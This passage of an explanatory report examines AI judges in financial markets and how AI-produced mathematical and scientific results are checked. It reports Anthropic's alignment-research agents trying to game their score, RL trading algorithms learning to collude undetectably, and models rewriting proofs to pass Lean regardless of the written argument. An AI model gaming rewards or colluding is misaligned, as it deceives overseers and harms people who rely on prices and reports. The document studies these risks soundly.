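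Approving a patent or a grant doesn't multiply errors the way tranching does, but it could if someone sold safe-looking claims on a portfolio that an AI judge had approved. Suppose a fund holds ten projects, each of which returns 3 if it is sound and nothing otherwise, and sells a senior claim that pays 9. The claim fails if fewer than three projects are sound. If the strict judge from the earlier example approved the projects, about 70% are sound, and the claim fails less than 0.2% of the time. If the lax judge approved them, 32% are sound, and the claim fails about 33% of the time. Mistaking the lax judge for the strict one overstates the average value of the projects by a factor of about two, but understates the risk of the senior claim by a factor of more than 200. This calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which mortgages didn't.

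Ratings also had a legal role, which AI scores would not have without new rules. Banks had to hold only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, so they wanted securities rated AAA even if they doubted the ratings.

In other respects, investors in mortgage securities were better placed than a funder with an AI judge. Their error came to light within a few years, while errors in a portfolio of early research might take a decade or more to show. Rating models were also simple enough for outsiders to imitate. Griffin and Tang's basic simulation had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's results, whereas nobody can reproduce a large language model's verdicts from a few published assumptions. But an AI judge is much easier to test than a rating committee. A funder can give it the same proposal a hundred times, changing one fact each time, to find out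 which assumptions the verdict depends on.

### Companies that write for machines

Companies have already adapted their filings to automated readers. Many investors use programs that download these filings and score their wording, for instance by counting negative words. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured a company's machine readership by how often machines downloaded its filings and how much of its stock was held by investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for machines to process and toned down language that algorithms score as negative.

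These companies might simply have had less bad news. To test this, Cao and colleagues looked at what happened when new ways of scoring text appeared. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published lists of words for measuring tone in financial documents, so companies could see which words a machine would count as negative. BERT, a language model that takes account of context, became available in 2018. The changes around these two events support the conclusion that machine readership caused the fall in measured negative sentiment.

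Some of this adaptation is useful, since clear formatting saves every reader time. The change in tone can mislead investors, because it was stronger among companies with more to gain. If every company cut its negative words by the same proportion, investors could still rank them correctly. But suppose one company would naturally use 20 negative words per thousand and another 30, and only the second edits its filing, down to 18. A program that counts negative words would then rate the second company higher, even though its news is worse.

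The study shows that companies change the signal, but it does not show that investors overpay as a result. An investor who knows about the editing can discount a positively worded filing or use a newer model that gives positive scores less readily, though companies can then adapt to that model too.

### What regulators fear and what surveys measure

Financial authorities have mostly discussed what AI might do to markets. Hansen and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, summarise the main concerns in slides from June. In its 2024 stability report, the International Monetary Fund listed herding, in which traders ignore their own information to follow the market, among the most cited risks of generative AI. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, warned the same year that widespread use of similar models could make traders act alike. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial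 Policy Committee raised a similar worry about market concentration.

These are reasons to watch AI in markets, but they don't establish how much investors depend on it. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) cites a survey in which the share of US workers using language models rose from 30% to 45% between late 2024 and mid-2025. That figure covers every kind of work. Commenting on the study, the economist Liu cites research that also finds growing use of generative AI in asset management.

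"Use" of AI can mean very different things. An analyst who has AI summarise a filing can still read it, but a fund that lets AI discard 950 of 1,000 companies will never look at most of them. An AI system that values a company or audits its accounts has a more direct effect, because other people may rely on its conclusions. To judge the risk, regulators would need to know which decisions depend on an AI's judgment, how much money is at stake and how many firms use the same model.

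### AI traders that ignore the crowd

The Federal Reserve study tested whether AI models herd. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but used four language models as the traders. The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

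In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own signals. In the second, the price-setter isn't sure there has been any news and adjusts the price too slowly, so following the crowd can be profitable. The table gives the share of each kind of decision, leaving out the rarer kinds.

| Decision | People, version 1 | AI, version 1 | People, version 2 | AI, version 2 | AI told when herding pays, version 2 |
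|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Follow the crowd whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Go against the crowd whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 7% |

The AI models never followed the crowd unless the researchers told them when doing so would be profitable. Hansen and Lee take this as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But there were large differences between models behind the average. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its own signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

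The models also avoided herding for a poor reason. They ignored what other people's trades revealed. In one case, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it should sell. But in the second version, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and a sale cancels one purchase. Three net purchases therefore make the odds about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal cuts them to about 4.9 to 1, which makes the asset worth 83, so the model should have bought at 62.

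A financial firm would probably correct this mistake because it costs money. The last column of the table shows what might happen then. The models were also less logical than they seemed. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and a quarter of all decisions were clearly backwards.

The experiment gives each trader a separate signal, which is a more serious limitation when applying its results to AI judges. In a real market, traders who ask the same AI model about a company may all receive the same opinion. If eight traders in the first version each buy on a good signal, and the price-setter assumes that their signals are independent, the price rises to 99.9. But if all eight signals came from one model, the evidence justifies a price of only 70, because there is a 30% chance that the asset is worth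 nothing. None of the traders has herded, because each has followed what looks like private information.

Other experiments that Hansen and Lee discuss had mixed results. Henning and colleagues (2025) found that AI traders priced assets close to their true value when they had full information about dividends and interest rates. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that language models preferred large companies and strategies that bet against the market. If many investors used such models, the preference for large companies could push up those companies' share prices.

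### Algorithms that learn not to compete

AI traders can also distort prices by colluding, or competing less so that they earn more. Hansen and Lee report that Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in simulations that trading algorithms can learn to do this. The algorithms used reinforcement learning, in which they tried different actions and repeated those that brought higher rewards.

Algorithms that trade on the same information can each earn more if they all buy less. Suppose two algorithms have information showing that an asset priced at 90 is worth 100. Each can buy one or two units, every unit bought raises the price by 1.8, and both pay the final price. If both buy two, the price reaches 97.2 and each earns 5.6. If both buy one, the price stops at 93.6 and each earns 6.4. Either could earn 9.2 by buying two while the other buys one, so restraint lasts only if each learns that buying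 two will lead the other to buy more next time.

The price is 2.8 below the asset's value when the algorithms compete and 6.4 below when they collude, which harms anyone who relies on the price. Both algorithms already have the correct value, so better AI judgement wouldn't remove this error. A regulator who looked for messages between the algorithms might find none.

### Has an AI verdict mispriced anything yet?

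No one has yet documented a mispricing in a real market that researchers could trace to an AI quality signal. Hansen and Lee said in June 2026 that AI adoption was at an early stage and its effects on whole markets had yet to appear. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the signals are harmless, because investors seldom publish the AI scores they act on, and outsiders would find it hard to connect a wrong price to a wrong score.

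Researchers could make the connection for credit ratings because they had the agency's model output, the rating it gave and the later downgrades. For an AI judge, they would need dated scores for many companies, records of who traded on them, and the eventual results. They would also need scores that changed for reasons unrelated to the companies, since otherwise a score and a price might both rise because of the same good news. A model update would provide such changes if it raised some companies' scores overnight when nothing about those companies had changed.

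Suppose an update to an AI judge raises its scores for 200 listed companies, and their shares gain 3% that day compared with 200 similar companies. If returns vary by 30% a year and are independent across companies, the margin of error on the one-day difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so researchers could be confident that the scores had moved prices. To show that the move was a mistake, they would have to see it reverse as results came in. Over two years, the margin of error grows to more than 8 points, so they would need about 1,600 companies in each group to detect a 3% reversal. An AI judge could therefore overvalue hundreds of companies by a few per cent without anyone being able to prove it, even with complete records. For unlisted companies, which have no daily share price, it would be difficult even to show that the scores had moved prices.

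## Cases in which AI results outran ordinary checking

Mathematics is a good place to see what happens when AI systems produce results faster than people can read them, because a wrong proof contains a definite mistake that a reader or a program can find. A wrong share price, by contrast, may never be noticed. AI research in other fields has had to rely on weaker checks.

### A counterexample short enough to post

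In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and gave a formula he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squashes space around each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Several mathematicians later claimed proofs that contained subtle errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* (2026).

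Alpöge's map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to three different places. Anyone can confirm this by substituting the numbers. The rest of the check, showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes longer but is routine. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) points out that a person can do the whole check by hand.

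Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map with a program called Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Others checked it with Lean the same day. Different people built the two programs, so it would be surprising if both had a fault that let the same false result through.

Finding the formula was much harder than checking it. A typical map of this size has 360 adjustable coefficients that must satisfy 1,329 equations. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. Van den Essen had worked on the problem since 1985 and couldn't see at first how Alpöge had found the example, but by September he had an elementary way to find one without AI (*An elementary way to find a counterexample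 to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Others developed the underlying idea further, and Gao extended it to every higher dimension (*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, 2026). The two-dimensional case is still open.

None of this required trusting Claude or Anthropic. But a counterexample is easy to check only if it addresses the right question. In another case, *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports that critics allege an AI system's disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture fails because it used a kind of group that the conjecture excludes. Someone who checked only the calculations in such a disproof could find them all correct.

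### What a proof checker guarantees

Most new results are too long to check by hand, so developers increasingly publish proofs in Lean, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof, and Lean rejects the file if any step of the proof doesn't follow.

This makes Lean unusually safe to use when an AI model is searching for anything that will pass the check. If the model tries 1,000 proofs and only one passes, the theorem in the file is still true, unless the checking program has a fault.

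People still have to check the file for shortcuts, such as an added axiom that makes the proof easy or the keyword "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof through. They also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone left "positive" out of the formal version, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would refute it, and Lean would accept the refutation.

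This comparison is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement is only one line long. Mathematicians had also accepted a proof since the 1990s, so Anthropic's computer-checked version confirmed a result they already believed.

The comparison was much harder for OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved the first half. Five outside physicists then compared the problem with the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, and in November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026). They also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written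 proof.

The physicists could vouch for the result because they only had to understand the problem, while Lean checked the proof. Understanding the problem is a much smaller task than following the proof, but it still requires specialists. A wrong definition could make a hard theorem easy, and only a reader who knows the field would notice.

A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude, and warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

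Newspaper accounts differ on whether anyone outside the team had checked the formal statement. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (2026) reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. Three days later, the same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed the statement. Both could be true, because "certified" may mean only that the specialists ran the code, not that they checked the statement.

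### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Another Millennium Prize problem asks whether, under these equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The prize's official description allows this as one version of the problem.

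According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the Lean version and verify it. OpenAI published both the proof and the Lean version, so outsiders could run the check themselves.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that the code doesn't check the paper's argument, although most readers would assume it does. One lemma in the written paper limits the size of a certain function and its derivatives. To control a given number of derivatives, the lemma requires information about four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result requires five more and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different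 argument.

The mismatch follows from how AI systems write formal proofs. A model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to get its proof accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned valid Lean code based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the false proof was correct.

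Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper's proof of it. A mathematician who uses a lemma from the paper might be relying on a claim that no program has checked.

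Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve this, because somebody would have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no computer can do in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out comparing a particular paper with its code. The researchers did this with help from GPT-6 Astra, but found the work slow and delicate.

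A proof checker can't settle who deserves credit either. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). OpenAI denied this. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It adds that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

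### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It supplied Lean proofs for many of them, but a company representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, 2026).

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a wrong plus or minus sign, which also invalidated a construction that the other two used. Bowkis and colleagues warned about this kind of dependence between papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Its own audit, rather than outside readers, found the problems.

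Outside experts could examine only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

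OpenAI had handled an earlier result very differently. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Assigning nine mathematicians to each of the 372 problems in the October release would take 3,348 assignments, and few people are qualified for any one of them.

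People who can't check a result can ask an AI to judge it. The writer Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most striking results, according to 24tv.ua. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. It may have found a real flaw, or it may have rejected a correct proof that it couldn't follow. Lee had no way to tell without an expert or a Lean proof. Her senior colleague had tried to read another of the manuscripts and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at a journal.

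The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, or 2.4% with the revisions included. These figures count only the mistakes that OpenAI found in its first days of looking, so they don't estimate the error rate. A random sample would be more informative. If experts checked 30 randomly chosen unverified manuscripts and found no serious errors, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 10% of the unverified ones had such errors. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to check about 300 and again find none.

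### When AI agents do the research

Outside mathematics, usually no program can confirm a conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on unpublished research questions from two NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

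The original authors were well placed to judge because they had already studied the same questions. They might have preferred their own approach, but few others could have assessed the work as quickly. A funder who asks an AI agent to investigate something new will rarely have such a judge.

Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often agents fail. If experts accepted half of all such results, they would still reject two in a row 25% of the time. If they accepted 75%, they would do so about 6% of the time.

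Anthropic tried a different check with its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on alignment problems and receive a score for their results. Carlsmith considers scored research like this the easiest kind to evaluate. But Anthropic reported in April and August 2026 that the agents had tried to game the score. It is reassuring that the safeguards worked in those cases, but nobody can count the attempts that went undetected, so nobody can tell from these cases what share of attempts the safeguards catch.

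### Robot chemists and a disputed enzyme

Somebody or something has to interpret a physical experiment, even if it seems a more reliable test than an opinion. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) described a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab. Its robots tried to make 58 compounds that computers had predicted would be stable. Software then analysed each sample's X-ray pattern to determine what it contained. After 17 days, the team reported 41 new materials.

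In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and other outside chemists (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The computers had predicted crystals in which each element occupies its own positions. In real crystals, different elements often share positions, and chemists already knew many of the resulting compounds. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this sort. Leeman and colleagues also found that the automated X-ray analysis wasn't yet reliable.

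The robots had made real samples and the X-ray patterns were real, but the software drew the wrong conclusions from them. Outsiders could find the mistake without repeating the experiments because the team had published its data. An investor who had valued the laboratory by its count of new materials would have needed a crystallographer to discover the problem.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Laboratory tests can show whether an enzyme works, but not how much of the idea came from the AI system. Finding that out would require comparing what the researchers told Claude with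 its responses.

How much help Claude had matters to anyone who treats the case as evidence about AI. If Claude found the system with little help, a funder might reasonably give it more freedom to choose research topics, but the discovery would be much weaker support for doing so if experts had supplied most of the idea.

### The checks compared

The table compares the kinds of check, including the reruns of ICML papers described earlier.

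| Check | Case | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | Jacobian counterexample | The conjecture is false in three dimensions | The two-dimensional case |
| Formal proof | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim | The theorem in the Lean file is true | Whether the written proof is right |
| Formal proof, with experts comparing the statement | Yang–Mills theory | The code addresses the first half of the problem, in five physicists' judgement | The second half |
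| Expert reading | Kirgis and colleagues' two studies | The original authors rejected the results | Whether other experts would agree |
| Rerun | ICML 2026 papers | Which results came out the same again | Conflicting results on 242 papers |
| Physical experiment, reanalysed by experts | The A-Lab's materials | The samples weren't new materials, in the chemists' judgement | How often software makes such mistakes elsewhere |

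Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee but also the narrowest. It could show that a trading program follows its written rules, but not that the rules will make money. It also could not show that a drug will work, because no set of axioms describes a patient completely. Formal proof can help most with inventions such as encryption methods and circuit designs, whose value depends on a precise property. Even then, a buyer has to check that the proved property is the one she needs.

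Expert reading can be used to check almost any kind of work, but experts can follow only part of what AI systems now produce, as the 722 manuscripts show.

### What cases can't show about error rates

People hear about the results a developer chooses to announce and the failures somebody exposes. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The October release included the number of problems the model had attempted, which is better, but a success rate still depends on the choice of problems.

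Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and claims to have solved 100, but 40 of those solutions are wrong. If its developer publishes only the ten claims that have passed a Lean check, every published result will be right. A funder who judges the model by its published record will expect almost no errors. If the funder then asks the model questions that Lean can't check, and its error rate is similar, about 40% of its answers will be wrong.

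Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids part of this problem by fixing the questions in advance. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 problems posed by Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget, so failures count as well as successes. This measures how often a system can solve such problems, but not how often it judges a wrong proof to be correct.

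Dramatic failures can make AI results seem less reliable than they are. The A-Lab case is well known because outside chemists re-examined its claims, and they may have chosen it because the claims looked doubtful. It does not show that automated laboratories are nearly always wrong. Estimating an error rate requires a sample chosen without regard to its results and a reliable check of every item in it.
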